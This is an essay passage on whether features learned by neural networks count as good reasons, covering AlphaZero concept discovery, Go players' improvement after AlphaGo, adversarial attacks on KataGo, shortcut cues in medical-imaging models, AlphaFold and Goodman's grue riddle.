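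How much "fragile" and "non-human" overlap depends on how researchers test for them. When researchers use ordinary networks to design small alterations to images and ask people to name the object, the networks' answers change but people's mostly do not. When they ask which of two versions looks more like a cat, the same alterations slightly affect people's choices. Larger alterations designed with robust networks change people's answers too. Before calling a feature non-human, researchers would have to say how large a change they allow, which networks they used to design it and what they asked people.

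A slight sensitivity to a pattern makes it a human reason only in the sense that it helped cause a few people's choices. There is little sign that people took the pattern as grounds for anything, since it rarely changed what they said was in the picture. Being unable to name the pattern would not show that they didn't use it as grounds, because people can't name most of the cues by which they recognise a face. But they rely on those cues every day, whereas the fragile patterns affected choices in the experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues only when the visible object did not determine the answer.

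The human standard therefore needs a cut-off. Many fragile features pass if people only have to agree with the network 52% of the time, but most of those features fail if people must rely on them in ordinary recognition. The experiments measure how strongly people respond to a feature, but they don't determine where the cut-off should be.

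## Chess and Go: teaching machine concepts to expert players

None of the perception experiments tried to teach people the patterns that networks use. Chess and Go are good places to try, because the best programs are far stronger than any person and the rules decide who has won, whatever anyone thinks of the moves. If experts can learn a machine's unfamiliar patterns, the human standard awkwardly implies that a pattern could become a good reason after an afternoon's lesson, even though neither the pattern nor the game had changed.

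### How AlphaZero learned chess

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess without training on human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the result. A search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations, concentrating on the promising ones, and usually produces better move probabilities than the network alone. AlphaZero plays against itself using this search, and training adjusts the network to match the search's probabilities and predict who won. The improved network makes the search better, which in turn produces better training examples.

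McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained such a network from random weights for a million steps and looked for human chess concepts in its internal activity. They wrote some concepts as formulas, such as whether a player has both bishops. They took others from Stockfish 8, an engine whose rules for evaluating positions came from human programmers. For each concept $c$ and layer $d$ they fitted a probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in that layer. For concepts with a numerical value, they minimised

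$$\sum_x \big(w^\top z_d(x) + b - c(x)\big)^2 + \lambda\|w\|_1 ,$$

where $z_d(x)$ is the list of numbers in the layer when the network looks at position $x$. The last term pushes most of the weights $w$ to zero. They fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and scored them on new positions. A probe that scores well shows that the layer contains the concept in a form that a simple formula can read.

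Probes detected many human chess concepts in the network. Most of these probes did poorly until about 32,000 training steps, then improved quickly. By 128,000 steps, the network's predictions implied piece values close to those beginners learn. King safety and mobility began to affect its predictions later than the simple count of pieces.

A machine can therefore arrive at human features without copying people, but the probes do not show that AlphaZero's play depends on them, since later layers can ignore information that an earlier layer contains. Some concepts also became harder to read late in training. As AlphaZero got stronger, for example, the probes predicted Stockfish's score for threats better at first and then worse. McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*,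 Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a different kind of chess network, whose early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy and whose deeper layers did so with only 50% to 65%. Either the deeper layers use other concepts, or they store the human ones in a form that the probes miss.

The patterns AlphaZero learns also depend partly on chance. In an opening called the Ruy Lopez, Black has two main replies that many players now consider equally good. Of four networks trained from different random starting weights, two gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and two gave the other nearly as much.

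### Finding a concept that has no name

Probes can only find concepts that somebody has already written down. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts without names. They represent a concept as a direction in a layer's activity, meaning a list of weights $v$, one for each number in the layer. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives every position a score, so a concept in this sense is a feature.

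To find advanced ideas, they compared two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the usual rating system in chess. At that distance the stronger player should score about 61% against the weaker. They kept positions in which the two versions chose different moves. For each position, AlphaZero's search supplies a preferred line of play and other lines that it explored and rated lower. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction in which the preferred line scores at least as high as a rejected one after every move:

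$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T .$$

Here $z_t^+$ is the layer's activity after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ is the same for the rejected line. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the sizes of the weights, tends to leave few non-zero weights. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the conditions as written, so a usable version must require the preferred line to score higher by some margin. For plans meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

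Suppose a layer has only three numbers. Subtracting the rejected line's numbers from the preferred line's gives 1, 0 and −3 after the first move, and 1, 0.5 and 2 after the second. The third number differs most, but in opposite directions at the two moves. If the required margin is 1, the solution with the smallest total absolute weight is $v = (1, 0, 0)$, which uses only the number that is higher in the preferred line after both moves. Schut and colleagues also used rejected lines that branch off later, which adds conditions and makes it harder for an accidental pattern to fit.

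Many of the directions this procedure finds represent known ideas or fit only one position, so the researchers apply two filters. The first tests whether a concept can be taught to another network. For each concept, the researchers collected positions, called prototypes, in which its inequalities hold. The student was the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. A comparison student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

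The second filter is for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activity on positions from grandmasters' games and on positions from AlphaZero's own games, and extracted a set of basic directions from each collection, $u_i^h$ for the humans and $u_i^a$ for AlphaZero. A concept's novelty score is the difference between the errors left when $k$ directions from each set are used to rebuild it:

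$$\min_{\beta}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^h\Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^a\Big\|^2 .$$

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Out of a thousand candidates, fewer than twenty would pass both filters.

"Novel" here means that AlphaZero's games express the concept better than grandmasters' games do. A grandmaster might understand a plan but seldom get the chance to play it, so the novelty score can't show that no person knew the idea.

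### The test with four grandmasters

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, names the four players who tried to learn the concepts: former world champion Vladimir Kramnik; Dommaraju Gukesh, who won the world title in 2024; former women's world champion Hou Yifan; and French grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had worked with McGrath and colleagues on the probing study, so he already knew AlphaZero's chess well.

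Each player studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. In the first phase, they solved four puzzles per concept, each a prototype of the concept with AlphaZero's move as the right answer. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated lines. In the third, they solved new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together, and puzzles were randomly assigned to the first or third phase.

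| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 points |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 points |

The paper does not reveal which player got which score. (It gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 out of 16.)

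In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero moved the bishop further along the same diagonal, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which are conventionally worth 6 points against the queen's 9. Without the pawn's advance, the sacrifice would lose. The players called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "something new", and one described a plan from the same concept as useful but "not natural".

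A player can check such an idea by playing out the moves, even if no book describes it. A faint pattern of pixels that predicts the label "cat" is unfamiliar in a different way, because people can confirm the connection only by counting how often it holds.

The scores are weaker evidence than the comments. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues call the gain statistically significant and give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. For eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual calculation gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is then less than three times its standard error, and the results for the 13 concepts come from only four players. If each player's score were equally likely to rise or fall, all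 four would rise one time in sixteen.

The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles before the final test, although the student networks were compared with one trained on random positions. The players may have improved because the first round of puzzles showed them what kind of answer to look for. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that top players search for non-obvious moves anyway. The reply is reasonable, but the player who gained most had solved nothing at first, which is roughly what one would expect from someone who began by choosing natural moves and then learned that they were wrong. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and its results support no stronger claim.

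Even so, it tells against the strict form of the human standard, on which a reason is good only if people already use it. The bishop manoeuvre worked before any grandmaster saw it. The looser form, which also admits reasons that people could recognise, can accept the manoeuvre. But the study can't show how many of AlphaZero's useful patterns pass that looser test, because its filters threw out nearly everything that a weaker network did not readily learn. (Whether a pattern that nobody can learn could still carry knowledge is a separate question.)

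### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go offers far more data. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A player removes a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying the last empty point next to it. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its most famous move was the 37th of the second game. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* recounts that AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose it.

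Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used KataGo, a strong, freely downloadable program, to estimate the player's chance of winning after the move played and after the best move KataGo could find. A move's score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so chances of 52% and 55% give a score of $100 - 3 = 97$. To measure novelty, they found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the collection. The earlier this move came, the more novel they considered the game.

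The quality of expert Go players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo won and superhuman programs became available. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. In the regression, ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 points and novel moves by about 1.1, so novel moves went from 0.6 points worse than other moves on average to only about 0.1 points worse.

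Comparing play before and after the programs appeared can't show that they caused the improvement, but military service in South Korea provides a comparison group. According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, Go players serving in the South Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The review also describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of play began to rise only after a free program appeared in early 2017, with younger players gaining considerably more.

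In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues measured "tension", or how many unsettled parts of the board depend on each other. They had KataGo estimate who would end up owning each point, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups and contested areas changed together. Many repetitions give a matrix of dependencies, whose largest eigenvalue is high when one move can affect many areas at once. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension was fairly stable until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then stayed above its old level. The rise started years before AlphaGo, at about the time earlier and weaker programs such as Crazy Stone were improving, so AlphaGo may have sped up a change already under way.

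### Learning an idea or copying a move

Players who memorise a program's opening moves can play better without understanding anything new. Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation explained the improvement in professionals' play after 2016. When they excluded the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice, the quality of the remaining moves still rose. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, although 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred moves improved too, and a memorised sequence would not help there.

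The first of these tests is less decisive because professionals study with various programs, and a move copied from one of them may not be KataGo's first choice. The other two are better because a player who reaches an unfamiliar position has to work out a move. Cerioli and colleagues add that today's professionals have not adopted the simple habits of the programs that play each other in computer tournaments, such as playing far from the previous move. Some copying surely happens as well. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep increase since 2017 in how often human moves match a program's, and suggests that people copy and pass on solutions found by machines.

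The chess study used new puzzles after the lesson, so the players could not have solved them by remembering particular moves. But every puzzle in the final test was an example of a concept they had studied, so a player who had only learned to distrust the obvious move would have done well. To distinguish that habit from understanding the concept, the test would need similar-looking positions in which the surprising move is a mistake. For example, it could include a position where the bishop manoeuvre is wrong because the pawn's advance does Black no harm.

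### How to beat a superhuman Go program

According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human Go player has passed an Elo rating of 3,900, while one version of AlphaGo reached 5,185. A player rated 3,900 would be expected to win about one game in 1,600 against that version. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program that won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacking program loses to human amateurs.

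The attacker wins by capturing a ring of KataGo's stones. It places a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds them, and the attacker then surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the whole ring.

People can do this too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without a computer's help. He won even after giving the program nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. The project's site, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that similar attacks have beaten ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt.

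KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it won again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested newer versions of KataGo and tried two more repairs. In one, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The table gives the win rates of attackers trained against each network. Visits are the positions the program examines before each move. A few dozen are enough for a recent KataGo to play better than any human.

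| Network under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on more rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on more rings | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more rings | 65,536 | 56% |
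| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

Training the separate attacker in the last row took less than 5% of the computing power used to train its opponent. The December 2023 figures for both search depths also appear in *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the work. Repairs and deeper search made attacks harder but did not eliminate the weakness.

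For the other repair, Tseng and colleagues changed the type of network. All the vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, whose reliance on small neighbourhoods might have made a large ring hard to follow. A program built on a transformer, which uses self-attention instead, also lost to rings. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never learn that the way it judges a group's safety is flawed. They also found a different weakness in the December 2023 network. An attacker could get it to give away two stones needlessly, then use a rule against repeating positions to revive a dead group. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

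The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. No successful fix seems to have appeared by late 2026, but nobody seems to have published attacks on the latest networks either.

### Bad reasons or limited ones

Tseng and colleagues define one kind of robustness as not making game-losing blunders that a human would avoid. KataGo's misjudgment of the rings is a fault even without the comparison to humans, because it forecasts near-certain victory and play under the rules of Go proves the forecast wrong a few moves later. Legal moves expose the fault, so nobody has to decide which changes are too small to matter, as they do with altered photographs.

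KataGo's judgements in ordinary games may still rest on good reasons. Suppose, as an invented example, that the network counts a large group as safe when it has plenty of connected stones. Large groups in ordinary games usually are safe, so the pattern supports the judgement there, but not when the group forms a ring. The positions that expose the weakness seem to be far from normal play. KataGo came out in 2019 and many professionals and enthusiasts used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the weakness before they did.

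How much the limit matters depends on the use. It is a serious defect in a program that plays strangers for money, because an opponent can steer the game towards a ring. Shin and colleagues, however, use KataGo to grade the moves of professionals who are trying to play well. Rings should seldom come up in those games, so the grades are probably sound on average.

A reason can be good even if it fails in rare positions, as the grandmasters' own reasons do. Players avoid giving up a queen for a bishop and a knight because it nearly always loses. AlphaZero found positions in which the trade wins, but the principle is still a good reason in most games.

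The programs respond to correction differently from the best human players. People find the variants of the ring attack hard to tell apart and can easily explain to a novice how to defend against all of them. The repaired networks beat the variants they had trained on but lost to new ones with a slightly different shape inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues conclude that what the networks learned did not carry over smoothly from one variant to the next. On this point, the training seems to have taught them shapes to avoid rather than the idea of a surrounded group.

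## Medicine and biology: accurate predictions from signals experts had missed

Medical predictions cannot be tested as quickly as a strange move in chess or Go, where the rules settle who won and a good move can prove its worth within a few turns. A model's answers can match patients' records because it has found something about the body or something about the hospital, and its accuracy on images like those it was trained on can look the same either way. Since 2017, networks have predicted several things from medical images that specialists did not know the images contained. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* gives the example of networks that predicted, from X-rays of patients' knees, how much pain the patients feel.

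### A patient's sex in a photograph of the eye

Ophthalmologists can't tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, found that neural networks can. They trained the networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on two other groups of 12,026 and 999 patients. The networks scored an AUC of 0.97 in both groups, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUC is the pair-ranking score that Zech and colleagues used for pneumonia.

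The two test groups came from the same sources as the training photographs, one from a British research project and the other from an American eye-screening service. Each group included both men and women, so the model could not have distinguished them by recognising the source. The British project also used the same model of camera for everyone.

*Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020), a letter about related work, pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the finding. Nikolas Pontikos, who signed the letter, then joined a team that replicated it with an AUC of 0.93, in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021). *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) reports values between 0.93 and 0.95.

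Heatmaps did not reveal what the networks used. The heatmaps from Poplin and colleagues mostly marked the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and came from smaller networks than the ones that scored 0.97. According to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, the model built by Korot and colleagues relied on the region around the fovea, the point of sharpest vision.

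### Teaching people to see the difference

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, looked for features that a person could measure. They trained a network on a few thousand photographs of healthy eyes, then used software to alter photographs until the network rated them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. From these impressions, the researchers made 14 specific guesses about how men's and women's eyes differ.

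Nine of the guesses held up on 100 new photographs. The researchers tested those nine on another 400, and five held up again. Men's retinal vessels had more branches, more branching points and a greater total length, and covered more of the upper quarter nearest the temple. The ring around the optic disc was darker in men. One of the clearest differences from the first round did not hold up in the second. Men's optic discs were larger by 0.71 standard deviations in the first 100 photographs, but by only 0.12 in the next 400, a gap that was no longer significant.

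Delavari and colleagues then showed 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people without medical expertise pairs of retinal photographs, one from a man and one from a woman, and asked them to pick the man's. After a lesson of about 15 minutes, which covered the differences and included 50 practice pairs with the right answers, the ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 51.6% to 65.9%. The other group improved about as much, from 52.0% to 66.2%.

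The AUC measures how often a network would pick the man's eye from a pair, so these scores can be compared directly with the networks' scores. People reached 66%. Delavari and colleagues' network reached 66% on one test set and 73% on another, and Poplin and colleagues' network, trained on about 540 times as many images, reached 97%. People have therefore not yet been taught most of the signal that the best network uses.

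It is also unclear which part of the signal people learned. The five differences are small, between 0.19 and 0.30 standard deviations on the 400 photographs. Even if they were independent, an ideal observer who combined all five would pick the man's eye in only about 65% of pairs. They are not independent, since a vessel network with more branching points has more branches. People who scored 66% may therefore have picked up other cues during the practice pairs. A comparison group that practised with feedback but heard no explanation would help to settle this.

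Separate evidence supports at least one of the five. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work that measured known features of the retina directly and used them to predict sex in young adults, with an AUC of 0.78. Women's retinas were brighter in green and blue, which fits the darker ring in men.

### Race in X-rays

Radiologists widely believe that they cannot identify a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, using three large collections of chest X-rays. The AUCs for Asian, Black and White patients were between 0.97 and 0.99 on new images from the collection a network was trained on, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on images from the other two. Networks also predicted race from CT scans, mammograms and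 X-rays of the neck and hand.

The team then tested the obvious explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.61 at most |
| Several factors at once | Predict race from age, sex, disease and build | 0.65 at most |
| Disease | Test the image network only on patients with no abnormal finding | 0.91 to 0.95 |
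| Bone density | Remove the brightest parts of the images | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Disease | Train on data with an equal distribution of diseases | 0.75 |

The signal was also spread across the image. Networks could usually predict race almost as well from a single ninth of the image as from the whole. They could still predict it after a filter had removed so much of the image that the radiologists on the team could not tell it was an X-ray. Networks trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital site also worked, so they were probably not just recognising where the image came from.

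Gichoya and colleagues conclude that none of these factors explains the result, and they report that they could not isolate the features responsible. But disease could account for part of the signal, because the AUC in the last row of the table is 0.75, far below the 0.91 or more that networks trained on images scored in the other tests. The lower score may instead have come from balancing the data, which may have left fewer images to train on. The tests on recorded factors are also limited, because an X-ray shows much more about a person's build than body mass index does.

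Later work leans towards explanations that have little to do with anatomy. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, which used ultrasound videos of the heart, predictions of age and sex carried over to other institutions, but predictions of race did not and seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) names technical settings, such as the direction from which the X-ray was taken, as major contributors to race prediction. *RadDiff* (2026) uses a program that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. It compared images that a network had confidently classified as White with images it had confidently classified as Asian, and concluded that non-biological factors largely drive the predictions. This method can find cues that correlate with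 the network's answers, but the network may not use those cues.

A network that can learn to predict race need not use race when it diagnoses disease. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods* cites work in which networks trained to detect a single disease carried about as much information about race as a network trained on everyday photographs, so they had relied on race only slightly, if at all. Errors can still differ between groups. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 117 chest X-ray models and attributes the differences to using one decision threshold for everyone. As a hypothetical example, if healthy patients in one group scored up to 0.6 and those in another up to 0.7, a threshold of 0.6 would raise false alarms only in the second group, even if the model ranked sick patients above healthy ones equally well in both.

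### Covid detectors that recognised the source

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a network from similar data. The 408 Covid images came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while the 112,120 images without Covid came from the US National Institutes of Health. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis. They also trained a second network on images from one region of Spain, which they expected to have fewer such differences, and tested each network on the other's data.

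The table compares their results with the studies of sex and race. The last column gives the share of the model's advantage over guessing that remained when it was tested on images from elsewhere.

| Prediction | Same source | Elsewhere | Margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex from the retina (Korot and colleagues), accuracy | 86.5% | 78.6% | 78% |
| Race from chest X-rays (Gichoya and colleagues), largest drop in AUC | 0.986 | 0.914 | 85% |
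| Covid, first dataset (DeGrave and colleagues), AUC | 0.992 | 0.76 | 53% |
| Covid, second dataset (DeGrave and colleagues), AUC | 0.995 | 0.70 | 40% |

The models' margin over guessing roughly halved on outside data, though the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the team worked, announced that their accuracy had halved.

DeGrave and colleagues considered other reasons for the drop. Simpler networks did no better. To check whether the drop came from Spanish patients who had tested positive without visible signs in their lungs, they counted patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted such signs, and the drop remained.

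DeGrave and colleagues then changed the images directly. The left-or-right markers, like the token in the pneumonia study, differed in style between the collections. When the team swapped the markers of one Covid image and one image without Covid, the network's odds of Covid for the second image rose from about one in a million to roughly even. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. In another image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the Covid images, also raised the odds sharply.

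The networks probably did not rely on these cues alone. DeGrave and colleagues trained another program to make images without Covid look as if they came from the Covid collection. The program changed the markers, but it also made the lungs cloudier, as the disease does. The researchers estimate that real signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance.

### Protein structure

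A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists long struggled to predict that shape from the order of the amino acids. In 2018, DeepMind's AlphaFold won the main international prediction contest the first time it entered. Teams in that contest predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so every test case is new.

Buckner speculated in 2020 that such success might depend on "interaction fingerprints", patterns spread along the whole chain that predict well but that people cannot understand. The fingerprint research he had in mind used the surfaces of already folded proteins to predict how proteins interact.

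Part of the signal AlphaFold uses is spread along the protein chain, but people understand it. Along with the protein's own sequence, AlphaFold takes in the sequences of related proteins from many species. Suppose the 20th and 85th amino acids touch in the folded protein, held together by opposite charges. A mutation that reverses one charge weakens the fold, and a second mutation that reverses the other restores it. Over millions of years, such positions tend to change together, so two positions that vary together across hundreds of related proteins are probably close in the folded shape, even if they are far apart on the chain.

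Biologists used this principle before AlphaFold. The pattern can't be seen in a single sequence, but the reason it works is easy to follow. The principle also implies that AlphaFold should struggle when few related sequences are known, and its accuracy does fall in those cases. It is much less clear how the network combines thousands of such hints into a precise structure.

A single mutation can stop a protein from folding, but AlphaFold will often still predict the normal shape because it relies on related proteins, and nearly all the evidence from their sequences is unchanged. This is the opposite of the error with the altered panda, where a tiny change to the input changed the network's answer even though the animal was the same.

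### Which checks separated discovery from mistake

The worst cues in these studies were the easiest for people to see, so unfamiliarity did not separate good cues from bad ones. Any radiologist can see a side marker or the position of a patient's shoulders, but no one who has looked for the pattern behind race prediction has found it yet. A rule that rejected features people cannot perceive would have kept the Covid markers and thrown out the retinal vessels, at least until Delavari and colleagues described them. A rule that kept only the features a specialist would use would have rejected both.

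Tests on images from elsewhere separated the cases better. The Covid networks lost about half or more of their margin over guessing, while the networks for sex and race kept most of theirs. But a network that relies on a bad cue can still pass this test if the cue occurs in both sets of images. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray in both datasets. If men were more likely to have Covid in both, a network could predict Covid partly by recognising men, and its score would hold up at the new hospital.

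Changing or removing a suspected cue gives more direct evidence about what a network uses. Swapping the markers showed that the Covid networks relied on them, which a drop in accuracy alone could not have shown. In the race studies, removing suspected cues has mostly ruled out candidates for the signal. The retinal study instead tested whether men's and women's eyes differ in the ways the network had suggested. They do for five features, whether or not the network relies on them.

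A known mechanism can also be a reason to trust a feature, as with the paired mutations in proteins. Researchers are looking for one in the retina, and *Sex-specific disease association and genetic architecture of retinal vascular traits* uses genetic data to study how retinal vessels differ between the sexes. But a plausible mechanism can mislead. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* cites radical mastectomy, which doctors long preferred on the theory that removing as much of the breast as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials disproved the theory.

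Teaching people a feature shows little more than that they can perceive it. A radiologist could quickly learn to diagnose Covid from the style of the side marker and would do very well on the first dataset. The retinal lesson is better evidence because the researchers had already confirmed the differences on photographs not used to train the network.

### What prediction leaves open

Poplin and colleagues also predicted which patients would have a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event within five years. The AUC was 0.70, close to the 0.72 of a standard European risk calculator, although only 150 patients in the test group had such an event. The calculator uses age, sex, smoking and blood pressure, among other factors, and networks can predict all four to some degree from the same eye photographs. The network may therefore have used only known risk factors. Researchers could test this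 by checking whether adding the photograph to those risk factors improves the forecast.

Even a real improvement in prediction would not show that changing the feature would help patients. A vessel pattern associated with heart attacks might contribute to them, or high blood pressure might cause both. A drug can change a warning sign without removing the danger, so a trial is needed to find out whether it helps. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* gives the example of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Doctors expected them to save lives after a heart attack, but they increased deaths from irregular heartbeats. *Artificial intelligence-driven multiple sclerosis diagnosis using genomic and medical imaging data* warns that researchers who look for signs of disease by prediction alone are likely to be misled by hidden common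 causes and by how patients were selected. It recommends methods designed to separate cause from correlation.

Researchers can't assign people a race in a trial, but they can vary how an image is taken. Some patients already have chest X-rays taken from both directions for their medical care. If a network's estimate of a patient's race changes with the direction, the estimate depends partly on the technical settings. If it stays the same, that explanation becomes less likely, although the test would not identify which feature of the body the network uses.

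## Goodman's riddle: which features may be extended to new cases

A doctor who trusts a network's reading of a new eye photograph assumes that a pattern in past photographs will hold in this one. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that nobody can justify such assumptions without taking for granted that new cases resemble old ones. The philosopher Nelson Goodman added in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that past cases fit many patterns that give different predictions for the next case. People extend some of these patterns and never consider the others. Goodman called a predicate projectible if people may properly extend past regularities involving it to new cases, and he asked what makes "green" projectible when other predicates that fit the same evidence are not.

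### Green and grue

Suppose every emerald examined before a certain time *t* is green. The natural conclusion is that all emeralds are green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for green things examined before *t* and blue things not examined before *t*. No stone changes colour at *t*. Every emerald examined before *t* is grue, so the same observations support "all emeralds are grue" just as well. But if all emeralds are grue, those not examined before *t* are blue.

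An obvious objection is that "grue" is a contrived word whose definition includes a date. Goodman answered with a companion word, "bleen", which swaps the colours.

| | Examined before *t* | Not examined before *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Green thing | grue | bleen |
| Blue thing | bleen | grue |

People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" using a date, as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen". The definitions are symmetrical, so they can't show which pair of words is the natural one.

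Richard Swinburne tried to save the reply by preferring words that people can apply without knowing how a thing is related to a particular time, place or object. Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, show that this rule excludes some words that can be extended to new cases and allows some that can't. A pollster can sensibly estimate from a random sample how many members of a group were born in France, although "born in France" refers to a place. A predicate can also lead to bad predictions without mentioning a date. Suppose we describe each emerald in a sample so exactly that no other stone fits, join the descriptions with "or", and add "or blue". Every examined emerald fits the resulting predicate, and extending it to the others implies that they are blue.

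### Habit and ancestry

Goodman's answer was that "green" is entrenched. People have used the word in many successful predictions, so it has become established in their language, while "grue" has no such history. Scholz (2024), in *Conceptual Spaces*, calls this a weak justification because it rests on past success and on standards that people have shaped to fit their practices. Past success also can't show that "green" predicts better than "grue", because up to time *t* every successful prediction about green emeralds would have succeeded equally well with "grue".

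Goodman (1984) later argued that an induction that uses the wrong categories is invalid even if its conclusion is true. If entrenchment decides which categories are right, a classifier that sorts images by a feature nobody has used before has no support for that choice at first. The feature could gain support through use. If ophthalmologists began to rely on the number of branching points in retinal vessels, that feature would become entrenched, even though the vessels would be the same as before.

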